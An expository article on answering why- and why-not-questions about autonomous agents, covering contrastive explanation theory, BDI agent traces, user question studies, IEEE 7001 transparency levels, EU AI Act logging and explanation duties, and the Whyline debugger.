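# Answering why- and why-not-questions about autonomous agents, and what their traces must record

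## What counts as an answer to a why-question about an agent?

An agent is a program or robot that chooses actions over time in pursuit of goals, such as a vacuum robot or a language model that books flights by calling other software. People who use, supervise or repair agents often want to know why an agent did something, or why it didn't do something else. Since the 2000s, researchers have worked out what counts as an answer and how a program could compute one from a record of its own run.

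A household robot cleans one room each morning. Its owner comes home to a clean bathroom and a dirty kitchen and asks, "Why did you clean the bathroom but not the kitchen?" The robot answers that someone was cooking in the kitchen, and that it only cleans empty rooms.

This exchange illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. An action is a step the agent itself takes, here driving to the bathroom and cleaning it. The owner has asked a why-question, a request for the reasons or causes of something the agent did or believed. It contains a why-not-question, which asks why the agent did not do or believe something the asker expected. The fact is what happened, here the cleaning of the bathroom, and the foil is the alternative that did not happen, here the cleaning of the kitchen. The robot's answer leaves out that its battery was full and the bathroom floor was dirty. Both helped cause the cleaning,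 but the battery had enough charge for either room and the kitchen floor was dirty too. A contrastive explanation keeps only what made the difference between fact and foil.

To answer a why-question, the robot needs a trace, a time-ordered record of its run. A useful trace might show that at nine o'clock the robot believed someone was in the kitchen, then picked the bathroom and drove there. Some authors define the word more narrowly. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) uses it for just the sequence of actions, with separate marks for which conditions held along the way. The trace also shows whether the question makes sense. "Why did you clean the bathroom?" presupposes that the robot cleaned it, so if the action is missing from the trace, the right response in Winikoff's scheme is "I didn't".

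Winikoff distinguishes contrastive questions, which ask about something the agent did compared with an alternative, from hypothetical ones such as "What would you do if the kitchen were empty?", which ask about something it did not do. The robot can answer a contrastive question by going back over its record, but to answer a hypothetical one it must work out a run that never took place. A hypothetical question such as "Would you have cleaned the kitchen if nobody had been cooking?" is still a fair way to check the robot's answer to a contrastive one. The situation in that question, a morning without the supposed cause (an empty kitchen), is easy to confuse with a morning in which the foil occurred (a clean kitchen).

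### The contrast inside the question

The case for treating why-questions as contrastive began with examples. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) revisits one that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used in 1980: why did Adam eat the apple? The question may ask why he ate it rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why it was Adam who ate it. "Because he was hungry" answers the first reading but not the second, since hunger would have been as good a reason to eat a pear. Van Fraassen concluded that the sentence fixes what needs explaining only together with a set of alternatives, the contrast class, which speakers usually leave unstated.

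In *Making a Difference*, Lipton claims only that many why-questions are contrastive. He proposes that the answer to such a question typically cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. He argues for this by rejecting two rival accounts, both of which are easy to apply to the robot.

One rival to Lipton's condition is to explain the fact by itself and then point out that it excluded the foil. The robot would explain why it cleaned the bathroom and add that it cleans only one room a day. That reply would work just as well if the owner had asked about the hall, so it doesn't identify what was special about the kitchen. The philosopher David Lewis proposed the other rival, which is to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. "The bathroom was dirty" passes this test, because dirt in the bathroom would not have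 caused the robot to clean the kitchen. But this is a poor answer when the kitchen was equally dirty. Lipton's condition excludes it, since the kitchen's dirt is the counterpart of the bathroom's. His condition does allow the answer that the bathroom was empty, because the kitchen was not.

Lipton also explains why people use foils. Suppose a car belches black smoke and its owner is given a complete causal explanation. Many of the causes also keep the car running, so removing one might only stop the engine. The owner does better to ask what distinguishes the smoking car from one that runs properly, since the answer will probably point to the fault. The same should hold for anyone debugging an agent. Lipton admits that his account is unfinished, though. He does not say in general how to find the counterpart of a cause, or what to do when there are several differences between fact and foil.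 If someone had been cooking in the kitchen and the robot had also ranked the kitchen last, it is unclear whether a good answer must mention both.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought these ideas to AI researchers with a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thought that most people building explainable systems relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, and that one finding they had missed was that explanations are contrastive. In a shorter position paper, *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and co-authors called this perhaps the most important result from that literature.

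Miller noted that people often leave the foil out of a why-question, which makes it harder for software to answer. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut. It doesn't help if the asker wondered why she did not turn on the air conditioning instead, because heat would explain either action. A program therefore has to ask for the foil or guess it. Miller also saw an opportunity, since a program that knows the foil can give a complete answer without knowing every cause of what happened. Miller complained that most existing systems for contrastive questions failed to find the difference between the fact and the foil, which is the part the asker needs.

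Gijsbers discusses an objection from the philosophers Humphreys and Markwick that not every why-question has a foil. Someone who sees a sample of copper burn green may want to know why it burned green, without wondering why it was green rather than red. The first reply is that the question still involves a contrast, between green and all the other colours. If the questioner rejects that contrast and every other one offered, Gijsbers argues, they are asking for everything that made a difference to there being a green flame at that place and time. That would mean the whole causal history of the flame, which nobody can supply. On this view, a contrastive explanation is only a fragment of a full explanation, but so is every explanation that anyone actually gives.

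Van Bouwel and Weber, whose position Miller reports, would not accept the reply. They hold that people ask plain questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that an unbroken causal chain answers them. Contrastive questions, they say, typically come from surprise. The dispute probably matters less for robots than for flames. An owner who questions a robot has usually expected something else, and if the owner is merely curious, a designer can choose where the causal explanation stops, for instance at the goals, beliefs and preferences that the program used. Even an explanation with a foil has to stop somewhere, because one can always go on to ask why the robot avoids people, and why its makers wanted that.

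### Causes and reasons

People also tend to stop at beliefs and goals when they explain one another's behavior. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), compare "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well" with "Anne was nervous about her results because she wanted to do well." The because-clause is the same, but in the first sentence it gives a reason, since Anne chose to study in light of what she wanted. In the second it gives only a cause, since she didn't choose to be nervous and may not know why she was.

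According to Malle and colleagues, a reason explanation carries two assumptions. The first is that the agent was aware of the reason. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room if she had no idea he had helped. The second is that the action follows from the reasons by ordinary practical logic, as when someone decides to run because they want to get in shape and believe that running will do it.

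Under the first assumption, a robot's trace must record what the robot believed at the time. Suppose the robot avoided the empty kitchen because it mistook a coat on a chair for a person. Its reason was still the belief that someone was there, and we couldn't recover that reason from a trace that recorded only where people really were.

People also explain intentional action by citing the background of the agent's reasons, which Malle and colleagues call a causal history explanation. "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy" is an example, since Kim presumably didn't reason that she was lazy and so should stay home. For the robot, the background might be a default that the manufacturer set. If the robot skids into a chair, the behavior is unintentional, so people expect a cause, such as a wet floor, and not a reason.

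Knobe and Malle divide reasons into beliefs, desires and valuings. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) adopts Malle's definition of valuings, which directly express a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome, as when someone appreciates snow. In the paper's software, a valuing is more narrowly a preference for one available option over another, and work on agents uses the term in this sense. An explanatory factor is any single belief, desire or valuing that forms part of an explanation.

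Winikoff and colleagues justify using this vocabulary for machines by citing experiments in which people explained the behaviour of robots in the same terms they use for humans. The experiments give good reason to think that people will understand such explanations. They do not show that robots have mental states, but the method does not require robots to have them, since a robot's "belief" can be an item of stored data that the program consults before it acts.

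### An agent built from beliefs, goals and plans

Programmers have written agents in roughly these terms for decades. A BDI agent is programmed with explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it is committed to). Its programmers also write a library of plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, which is the goal or event it responds to; a context condition, which is a test on the agent's beliefs that must hold before the agent may use the plan; and a body, which lists actions and further goals. Some programming languages call the context condition a guard.

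The agent runs in a cycle. When a goal or event comes up, the agent looks for plans with a matching trigger and tests their context conditions against its current beliefs. The plans that pass are the applicable plans. The agent selects one, commits to it and works through the body. Where the body contains a further goal, the search for a plan begins again one level down. For the cleaning robot, whose morning goal is to clean one room, the search might come out like this:

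| Plan | Context condition | Belief at nine o'clock | Applicable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | Kitchen is empty | Someone is in the kitchen | No |
| Clean the bathroom | Bathroom is empty | Bathroom is empty | Yes |
| Clean the hall | Hall is empty | Hall is empty | Yes |

This was a choice point, a moment in the run when the agent could have acted differently, and the kind of answer now depends on the foil. If the owner asks about the kitchen, the explanation is a belief, because that plan was never available. If the owner asks about the hall, the explanation is a valuing rather than a belief about who was where, because both plans were applicable and the robot preferred the bathroom.

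Plans can also fail during execution. If the robot finds the bathroom door locked, it returns to the choice point and tries another applicable plan. If none is left, the goal fails. Winikoff and colleagues therefore allow a previous failed attempt as another kind of factor in an explanation. A later section explains how a program formally derives all these factors.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

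An answer can have the right form and still be wrong about the agent. A faithful explanation reports what produced the behaviour, whether or not it sounds plausible. Suppose the robot's program never checked for people and cleaned the rooms in alphabetical order, one a day. The answer about the cooking would sound as sensible as before, and someone really was cooking, but the answer would mislead the owner. Keeping everyone out of the kitchen the next morning would not get it cleaned, because the hall would be next.

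Miller makes a related distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. A justification shows why the decision was a good one and need not describe how the system reached it. Miller even allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, if the aim is to win trust or get people to act in some positive way. Such an explanation could seriously mislead someone trying to find a fault. A contrastive explanation, however, can omit most of the causes and remain faithful, provided the difference it names caused the agent to choose one action over the other.

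BDI agents have an advantage here. The program really does consult its beliefs and context conditions at each choice point, so an explanation in those terms can be both familiar and faithful. Valuings are the weaker spot. In Winikoff's scheme, if a plan was available and the agent took another, the explanation states that it preferred the other. This is correct for an agent that ranks its options. For an agent that picks at random among its applicable plans, the explanation would report a preference that never existed. (Winikoff treats plans that the agent tries in a fixed order separately, and attributes no valuing there.)

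The risk is greater when nobody can inspect the program. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) treats the reliability and interpretability of an explanation as separate aims that tend to conflict. For a complex machine-learning model, the most reliable explanation would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the most interpretable might be a simple but misleading story. The paper warns that people who interpret such agents from outside attribute to them the intentions a human would have had, and may deceive themselves. People attribute human qualities very readily. In 1944 the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed a film of two triangles and a circle moving about a screen to viewers, who described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities.

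## Who asks agents for explanations, and what do they ask?

People other than the owner might also question a cleaning robot. Suppose a hospital buys the same model, and one night it stops in a dark corridor and a nurse trips over it. The nurse wants to know whether it will happen again. The facilities manager, who operates the hospital's robots, must decide whether to change a setting or take the machine out of service. A programmer at the manufacturer looking for the fault needs far more detail than the nurse or the manager could use. If the injury is serious, an investigator may have to work out months later what happened and why, and a lawyer may then use the findings to argue about who should pay.

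Other people who ask for explanations have never used the agent. When a bank turns down a loan on a program's recommendation, the applicant has usually not seen the program and can't try it out. The applicant might learn from an explanation whether the decision is worth contesting, or what to change before applying again.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard sorts people who ask for explanations into five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Developers and operators appear only as people who apply the standard, although programmers also have many why-questions when they debug. For users, Winfield and colleagues think an explanation should build confidence in the system and keep that confidence at the right level. They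 imagine the user of a care robot asking "why did you do that?" but also "what would you do if I fell down?" A vulnerable person needs to know what the robot will do, and explanations of its past actions help with that only indirectly.

The groups overlap in practice. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) cites interviews in which people shifted between the viewpoints of different roles, including roles that were not their own. The hospital's manager would probably think like an investigator on the morning after the accident. The same question can also call for different answers. A novice who asks why the robot stopped may only want to learn how it works, while an expert may be looking for someone to blame.

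### Question types for software that senses and acts

In 2009, Brian Lim and Anind Dey made an early attempt to measure what users want to know about context-aware applications, which sense a user's situation and act on it without waiting for a command. For example, a phone might silence itself when it detects a meeting. Their paper, *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, reports two experiments that used scenarios about four applications. In the first, they sought to find out what participants wanted to know and under what circumstances. In the second, they asked participants which types of information they would want and whether receiving it would satisfy them.

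Lim and Dey's question types carry over easily to the cleaning robot:

| Question type | Example for the cleaning robot |
|---|---|
| What | Which room did you clean? |
| Why | Why did you clean the bathroom? |
| Why Not | Why didn't you clean the kitchen? |
| How To | How can I get you to clean the kitchen? |
| What If | What would you do if the kitchen were empty? |
| Inputs | What do you check before you choose a room? |
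| Outputs | Which rooms can you choose from? |
| Certainty | How sure were you that someone was in the kitchen? |

A What If question asks how the agent would behave in a given situation, while a How To question asks what situation would produce a given behaviour. Both are hypothetical, so answering either one requires more than the trace.

Lim and Dey also considered how demand changes with circumstances, such as how critical the situation is and whether the application has behaved appropriately. Someone whose phone goes quiet in a meeting may want no explanation, but the same person may want several if the phone has silenced a call from a hospital. An application that always offered every explanation would mostly be a nuisance. The study measured only what people said they wanted. In a separate controlled experiment, Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested whether explanations helped people.

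Later researchers have drawn up similar lists, including one for planning systems. Winikoff and colleagues describe a question bank that Liao and co-authors prepared for interviews with 20 designers at IBM. It covers How, Why, Why Not and What If questions, and splits How To questions into two kinds. A loan applicant who has been refused would ask "How to be that?", meaning what would have to change for a different outcome. An accepted applicant who is thinking of changing jobs would ask "How to still be this?", meaning what could change without affecting the outcome.

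### What people would ask a household robot

Lists like these show designers which questions are possible, but not how often each comes up. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people recruited online. Each participant watched four or five short videos and read two texts, chosen at random from a pool of 15 videos and 7 texts. The videos came from public demonstrations of real robots cooking, folding laundry, feeding a cat and doing other chores. The texts reported what a robot had done while its owner was out, and a few included a mishap such as a broken plate.

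Participants wrote down questions they would want the robot to be able to answer, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. They were instructed to write questions that would make the robot account for its own behaviour, not general questions about the world. If anything, that wording should have encouraged why-questions.

One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 questions and agreed with the first on 79 percent, so the boundaries between categories are a little unclear.

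| Category | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | What temperature did you cook the food at? |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you do that faster? |
| Assessment of the task | 10.7% | Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? |
| State of the environment | 8.1% | What items do we have to make a meal? |
| Time | 6.5% | How long did it take you to tidy the room? |
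| How did you know | 6.4% | How does the robot know when the food is ready to be served? |
| Mental state | 6.2% | Did you enjoy the task? |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? |
| How did you decide | 5.4% | How did you pick the lunchbox items? |
| Future actions | 4.3% | Will you dry the dishes after washing them? |
| Technical details | 2.7% | How do you see the objects around you? |

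Only 190 questions, about one in ten, were why-questions. Of these, 54 were why-not-questions, which named an explicit foil, something else the robot could have done. One participant asked, "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" Why-not-questions, like the owner's question about the bathroom and the kitchen, make up about 3 percent of the dataset.

Participants also rated why-questions second to last in importance, at an average of 3.58, just ahead of questions about the robot's mental state. Wachowiak and colleagues compared the ratings using a statistical model that allows for the fact that some people rate everything highly and some scenarios invite more serious questions. Questions about potential issues rated highest, at 4.01. These mostly ask what the robot would do if something went wrong, or how it makes sure that it does the job correctly. Questions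 about how the robot knew something also scored well. But the gap between the highest and lowest categories is only about half a point, and no category averaged below 3.5. The ranking suggests that people care somewhat more about safety and failure than about reasons, not that they have no interest in reasons.

Novices asked more about plain facts. The 76 participants who rated their experience with robots as low devoted 23.3 percent of their questions to execution details and 9.8 percent to the state of the environment, against 15.7 and 3.1 percent for the other 24. The more experienced group asked more about potential issues and about how the robot made its decisions. That group was small, though, and only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional developers.

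### How far this counts against a focus on "why"

Wachowiak and colleagues point out that most work in explainable robotics concerns why-questions. By their figures, a household robot that could answer only why-questions would be unable to answer about nine in ten questions. I still expect why-questions to matter more in daily life than in this dataset, because of how the study worked.

People tend to ask why when something surprises them, but the videos mostly showed robots succeeding at ordinary chores. Wachowiak and colleagues want to add videos in which the robot makes a mistake or breaks a social norm. Their participants also saw each robot do each task only once. New users may well ask what else a robot can do, but after living with it for a year they are more likely to ask why it did something different today.

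Counting only the why-questions also understates people's interest in reasons. "How did the robot know the right time to feed the cat?" asks for the grounds of a belief, and "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" can be a request for the reasons behind a choice. Including the categories these two questions belong to raises the share to roughly a fifth. But some of the added questions are about method. Wachowiak and colleagues give the example of a robot that explains how much water it gave the plants by saying that it measured the soil moisture and compared it with a target.

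The dataset strongly supports the view that a robot should be able to report what happened before it tries to explain why. Execution details accounted for 36 percent of the questions about texts but only 16 percent of those about videos, where participants could see the details for themselves. An owner who comes home to finished chores is in much the same position as someone reading a text. The robot could answer many of that owner's questions from a trace that records details such as the cooking temperature or where it put the keys, without any theory of explanation.

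Other questions need information that a trace of past actions doesn't contain. The robot needs a list of its abilities, or some way to predict them, to say whether it can wash the windows. If a user asks what it would do if it dropped a plate, it needs a way to work through a case that hasn't occurred. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model placed between the robot and its user may make up an answer when the data are missing. The user would have no easy way to tell that the answer was made up.

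### What IEEE 7001 asks for

The draft that Winfield and colleagues describe became IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of the five groups. The table gives shortened versions of the levels for users and accident investigators. The investigators' column follows the draft's version for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
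|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | General information on how the system works, such as a manual | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
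| 4 | Answers to "what if?" questions | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

In the draft, level 3 for users calls for a "why did you just do that?" function that, on request, explains the robot's previous action in speech or on a screen. Winfield and colleagues deliberately included levels 3 and 4, which were beyond the state of the art in robotics at the time, because they wanted the standard to push designers past current practice.

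A system can comply with the standard without answering any questions, because compliance requires only level 1 for at least one group, and a decent manual may be enough for that. Winfield and colleagues concede that a bare claim of compliance would mislead people, and they want manufacturers to state the level for each group separately. They sensibly leave the choice of level to an assessment of the ethical risks, because a robot vacuum and a driverless car should not have to meet the same demands.

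Even level 3 does not guarantee the answer the robot's owner wanted. Winikoff and colleagues note in their comparison that the standard covers "why?" and "what if?" questions but not why-not-questions or explicitly contrastive ones. A robot could meet the requirement by replying that it cleaned the bathroom because the bathroom was dirty, without telling the owner anything about the kitchen.

They also find that the standard does not require evidence that an explanation matches the system's real reasons. Its definition of transparency requires honest information, but a developer may honestly believe in an explanation facility that gets the reasons wrong. They therefore include a question in their own scoresheet about the steps the developer took to make explanations reliable. When they applied the scoresheet to ChatGPT as a recommender of things to do on a city visit, ChatGPT handled a good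 range of questions, but they found no information on measures to make its answers reflect its actual reasons.

### A flight recorder for robots

The part of the standard that covers investigators draws heavily on aviation. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", a device like an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant data about the robot's internal state. They argued that without this record, investigators could not find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and nobody could properly assign responsibility.

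Whether investigators can use the recorder to find out why something happened depends on what it records. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars that carried only simple event recorders, whose data showed what went wrong but not why. A level 2 log would have the same problem for the cleaning robot. It would contain the camera images and the movement towards the bathroom, but an investigator could not tell from these whether the robot believed the kitchen was occupied or had merely ranked it last.

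Winfield and colleagues illustrate the standard with a fictional company that designs a robot vacuum for hospitals. For investigators they choose level 3, which covers the robot's high-level decisions but not its reasons, which they consider inessential because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. For users they choose level 2, so the robot would not answer why-questions either. Leaving reasons out of the log may be adequate if the robot's rules are simple enough for an engineer to infer the reason from the decision and the sensor data. But it would not be adequate if two different rules could have produced the same decision, because the log would not show which one did.

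Even a log that includes reasons is not an explanation. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a service robot that fetches coffee and keeps a reliable record of what it did and why. The record could support answers to many kinds of question, but the developers have to put each answer together by hand, which the nurse in the corridor could not do.

For some askers, the log alone is arguably enough. The standard's drafters disagreed about whether a system should have to provide an explanation or only the underlying information. An explanation that the system generates is an interpretation of events and may introduce errors or bias, so an investigator has good reason to prefer the raw record as evidence. An ordinary user, though, can do little with a raw record. The requirements to provide a record and an explanation serve different people, so a manufacturer that meets one still has to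 meet the other.

### Logging and explanation in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also contains a duty to log and a duty to explain, but they fall on different parties and cover different systems. Both concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems in fields listed in its Annex III, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are part of products that safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A household robot vacuum would probably fall outside both groups.

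Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. The record should help people spot risky situations and monitor the system in use. *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, a 2023 analysis of the draft Act, treats such record-keeping as compliance-oriented transparency rather than transparency that empowers users. Article 12 does not require the system to record its reasons or the options it passed over, and it does not require anyone to use the log to answer questions.

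Article 86 sets out the duty to explain. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The organisation that used the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must provide the explanation, not the company that built it.

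The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and changed its dates, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 12, now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products. The logging duty for products may also shrink, because an amendment in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the European Commission limit certain requirements, including Article 12, where other product law protects people at least as well.

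The start date of Article 86 is less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) says this general date still stands, with only individual obligations and certain categories of system postponed. On that reading, the right to an explanation may already apply. But the right applies only when a high-risk system is used, and the omnibus delayed the rules for those systems. A deployer might therefore argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

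Even when Article 86 applies, people may not get the answer they want. A refused loan applicant is in effect asking a why-not-question, and would probably also like to know what change would reverse the decision, but the article mentions neither. A bank might list income, existing debts and payment history as the main elements of its decision without identifying which one made the difference between refusal and approval. The article also does not require the bank to derive its explanation from the system's log.

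AI-controlled medical devices will have to keep logs from August 2028, unless the Commission limits the requirement. But Article 86 gives a patient injured by such a device no right to an explanation of what its log contains, because the article does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a product.

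## Does asking a program "why?" speed up debugging?

A programmer at the cleaning robot's manufacturer asks "why?" to fix something. Suppose the robot skips a kitchen that is dirty and empty. The mistake that caused this may lie much earlier, perhaps in the code that decides whether a blurry shape is a person.

Ordinary debugging tools follow a program forwards. The programmer can set a breakpoint, which pauses the program at a chosen line, and step through the code from there. The programmer can also add print statements that show values as the program runs. Either way, the programmer must first guess which part of the code matters, and a wrong guess usually means running the program again. In *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output*, Ko and Myers report that in their investigations, developers' first guesses were wrong almost 90 percent of the time.

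Their alternative, the Whyline, lets programmers start from what they saw go wrong and ask about it. They built it first for Alice, a simple language for making animated 3D worlds, and then for Java, which professionals use for large programs.

### How the Whyline works

In *Designing the Whyline* (2004), Ko and Myers describe a programmer they call Ellen, who was making a Pac-Man game in Alice. Pac was supposed to shrink when the ghost caught him, but he didn't. Ellen pressed a "why" button and picked "why didn't Pac resize" from a menu. The answer showed the test that had blocked the resizing. Her own code kept Pac from shrinking once he had eaten the big dot, and he had already eaten it. The program was working as she had written it, and without the tool she might have looked for an error that did not exist.

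The Java version works from a recording of the program's run. As Java loads each part of the program, the Whyline inserts instructions that write 55 kinds of event to disk, including changes to variables, calls from one part of the program to another, the outcomes of tests, and mouse clicks. After the program stops, the tool uses these events to redraw everything that appeared on the screen. The programmer drags a slider to the moment when something looked wrong and clicks on it.

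The click brings up a menu of questions. The tool draws the "why did" questions from the recording and finds the "why didn't" questions by searching the code for instructions that could have changed the item. For example, it offers "why didn't this color = red?" only if red appears in the code as a possible value. To keep the menu short, it leaves out parts of the program that the programmer neither wrote nor used directly.

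The Whyline answers a "why did" question by following dependencies backwards. These include data dependencies, which link a value to its source, and control dependencies, which link an instruction to the test or call that made it run. In Ko and Myers's example, someone using a painting program mixed a colour with three sliders and drew a line, which came out black. Asking why the line was black led back to the event that created the colour, where the code had used the green slider for the blue part of the colour. The tool presents each further step back as a follow-up question, so the programmer doesn't have to follow the whole chain at once.

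### Code that never ran

An event that did not happen leaves nothing in the recording to trace back from, so for a "why didn't" question, the Whyline starts from the instruction that should have run. It first checks whether the instruction did run, because programmers often misread what they saw on the screen. If it did not, the tool looks at the method (a named block of code) that contains the instruction.

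If the method ran but a test inside it came out the wrong way, or an error cut it short, the Whyline shows that event and, for a test, where the value came from. If the method never ran, the tool finds every place in the program that could have called it and repeats the search for each. If there is no such place, the tool reports that nothing calls the method. Several of the Alice programmers had written code to move the ghost or eat the dot and forgotten to connect it to anything.

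A programmer may also ask why something got one value and not another, such as why a text box is grey and not red. The Whyline compares the path that red would have taken through the code with the path that grey took, and finds where they diverge. This is very close to a contrastive explanation, with grey as the fact and red as the foil.

These answers need the program's code as well as a record of what happened, so the Whyline saves the code too, including parts that the program refers to but never loaded. Its "why didn't" answers are still less dependable than its "why did" answers, because some Java programs determine which method to call only while they are running. The tool may then wrongly report that nothing calls the method.

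### What the experiments found

Ko and Myers observed four master's students using Alice without the Whyline and later five others using Alice with it. Everyone had 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game with six required behaviours. The students with the Whyline completed 3.2 behaviours on average, about 40 percent more than the 2.25 completed by the others. The same six bugs came up in both groups, so Ko and Myers could compare how long people took to find the error after noticing the failure.

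| What the programmer got wrong | Seconds without the Whyline | Seconds with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shrank Pac to size 0, which Alice ignores | 330 | 38 |
| Set the distance for touching a dot too small | 207 | 27 |
| Did not realise that directions were relative | 182 | 28 |
| Mistook one dot for another | 91 | 9 |
| Never called the code that moves the ghost | 75 | 8 |
| Never called the code that eats the big dot | 49 | 10 |

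The totals are 934 and 120 seconds, which gives the often-quoted reduction by a factor of nearly 8. That figure covers only the search for these six errors. Programmers also write and repair code, which is presumably why the gain in finished work was so much smaller.

The comparison involved only nine people and was not randomised, since the group without the tool came from an earlier study. Ko and Myers also improved the Whyline between sessions. The first participant had a version without "why didn't" questions, wanted to ask one, and decided "this thing is useless." Such questions made up 68 percent of those Alice programmers asked in earlier studies, and 19 of the 24 asked in this one. Their share was far larger than among the questions Wachowiak and colleagues collected for household robots, presumably because a programmer with a bug already has a specific expectation that the program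 has failed to meet.

The first Java test had a similar weakness. Nine people, most of them self-described novices, looked for the slider bug with the Whyline, and Ko and Myers compared them with 18 self-described experts from an earlier study. The median time was 4 minutes with the tool and 10 without it. Among the Whyline users, the novices tended to be faster than the skilled developers. The novices asked why the line was black, while the skilled developers first formed a theory about the sliders and looked for a question that would test it.

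The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009). Twenty master's students in software engineering, with a median of 1.5 years in industry, worked on two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a design program with 150,000 lines of code. Ten used the Whyline, and the other ten used a breakpoint debugger built into the same interface, so the groups differed only in their debugging tools. The students had 30 minutes per bug to find the cause and recommend a change.

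The claim that the Whyline makes developers twice as fast is based only on the first bug report, which asked for the removal of a checkbox. All ten Whyline users succeeded, compared with three people in the other group, and the Whyline users were about twice as fast. The second report concerned a drop-down list that left out a class when another class had the same name. Four Whyline users succeeded and nobody in the other group did, but the groups did not differ in speed because people in both reached the time limit.

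That bug also suited the tool. A developer would normally search the code for the words next to the checkbox, but ArgoUML kept those words in a compressed file of translations, so that search failed. A Whyline user could click the checkbox instead. None of the participants knew the ArgoUML code, and none could edit the program to test an idea, which developers often do. Ko and Myers acknowledge that these restrictions may have affected the results, but it is hard to attribute the whole gap of ten to three to them.

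The experiment provides almost no evidence about why-not-questions. Nobody asked one about the checkbox, and nobody asked more than two about the list, even though the complaint was that something was missing from it. Whyline users usually started from the entry that did appear. Some "why didn't" answers took up to a minute to compute, which frustrated participants, but Ko and Myers could not tell whether they avoided these questions or did not need them.

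The Java Whyline has other limits that matter for agents. It cannot practically handle recordings longer than a few minutes, because the data become too large to load and process. Recording also slows an interactive program by a factor of 2 to 8, and a bug that depends on timing may not appear while the tool is recording. The tool has no information about what the program should do, and it often led people to the faulty method without helping them see what was wrong with it.

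### Asking agents why

In *Debugging is explaining*, Hindriks (2012) proposed why-questions for agent programs. He argues that an agent's beliefs and goals supply the reasons for an action, while its rules largely determine which action it takes. An answer can therefore cite the rule that applied and the condition that made it apply, and the programmer can then ask why the agent held the belief involved. For the skipped kitchen, the programmer would start from "the robot believed that someone was there" rather than from thousands of changes to variables.

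According to Winikoff's *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions* (2017), Hindriks apparently did not know of the Whyline. He sketched his questions and answers in English, and there is no sign that he implemented them. Winikoff turned the idea into formal definitions and a working program, which the next section describes.

Winikoff gives several reasons why agents are harder to debug than ordinary programs. Agents do several things at once, so a cleaning robot might abandon the kitchen because a separate plan to recharge took over. Their surroundings change, so the programmer may be unable to recreate the conditions in which the robot went wrong. Some agent languages also recover from failure automatically. If a bug makes the plan for the kitchen fail, the robot tries the hall, cleans it and reports success. The only symptom is a dirty kitchen, and the programmer has to notice that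 the robot cleaned the hall only because its plan for the kitchen failed.

These difficulties make a good record more valuable, but they don't show that why-questions would help agent programmers as much as they helped the Java users. No controlled study appears to have tested this. Winikoff illustrates the method on a worked scenario, without participants. In the nearest evaluation, which did not test why-questions, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017) found that agent programmers preferred a debugger that follows the source code to one that follows only the agent's decision cycle.

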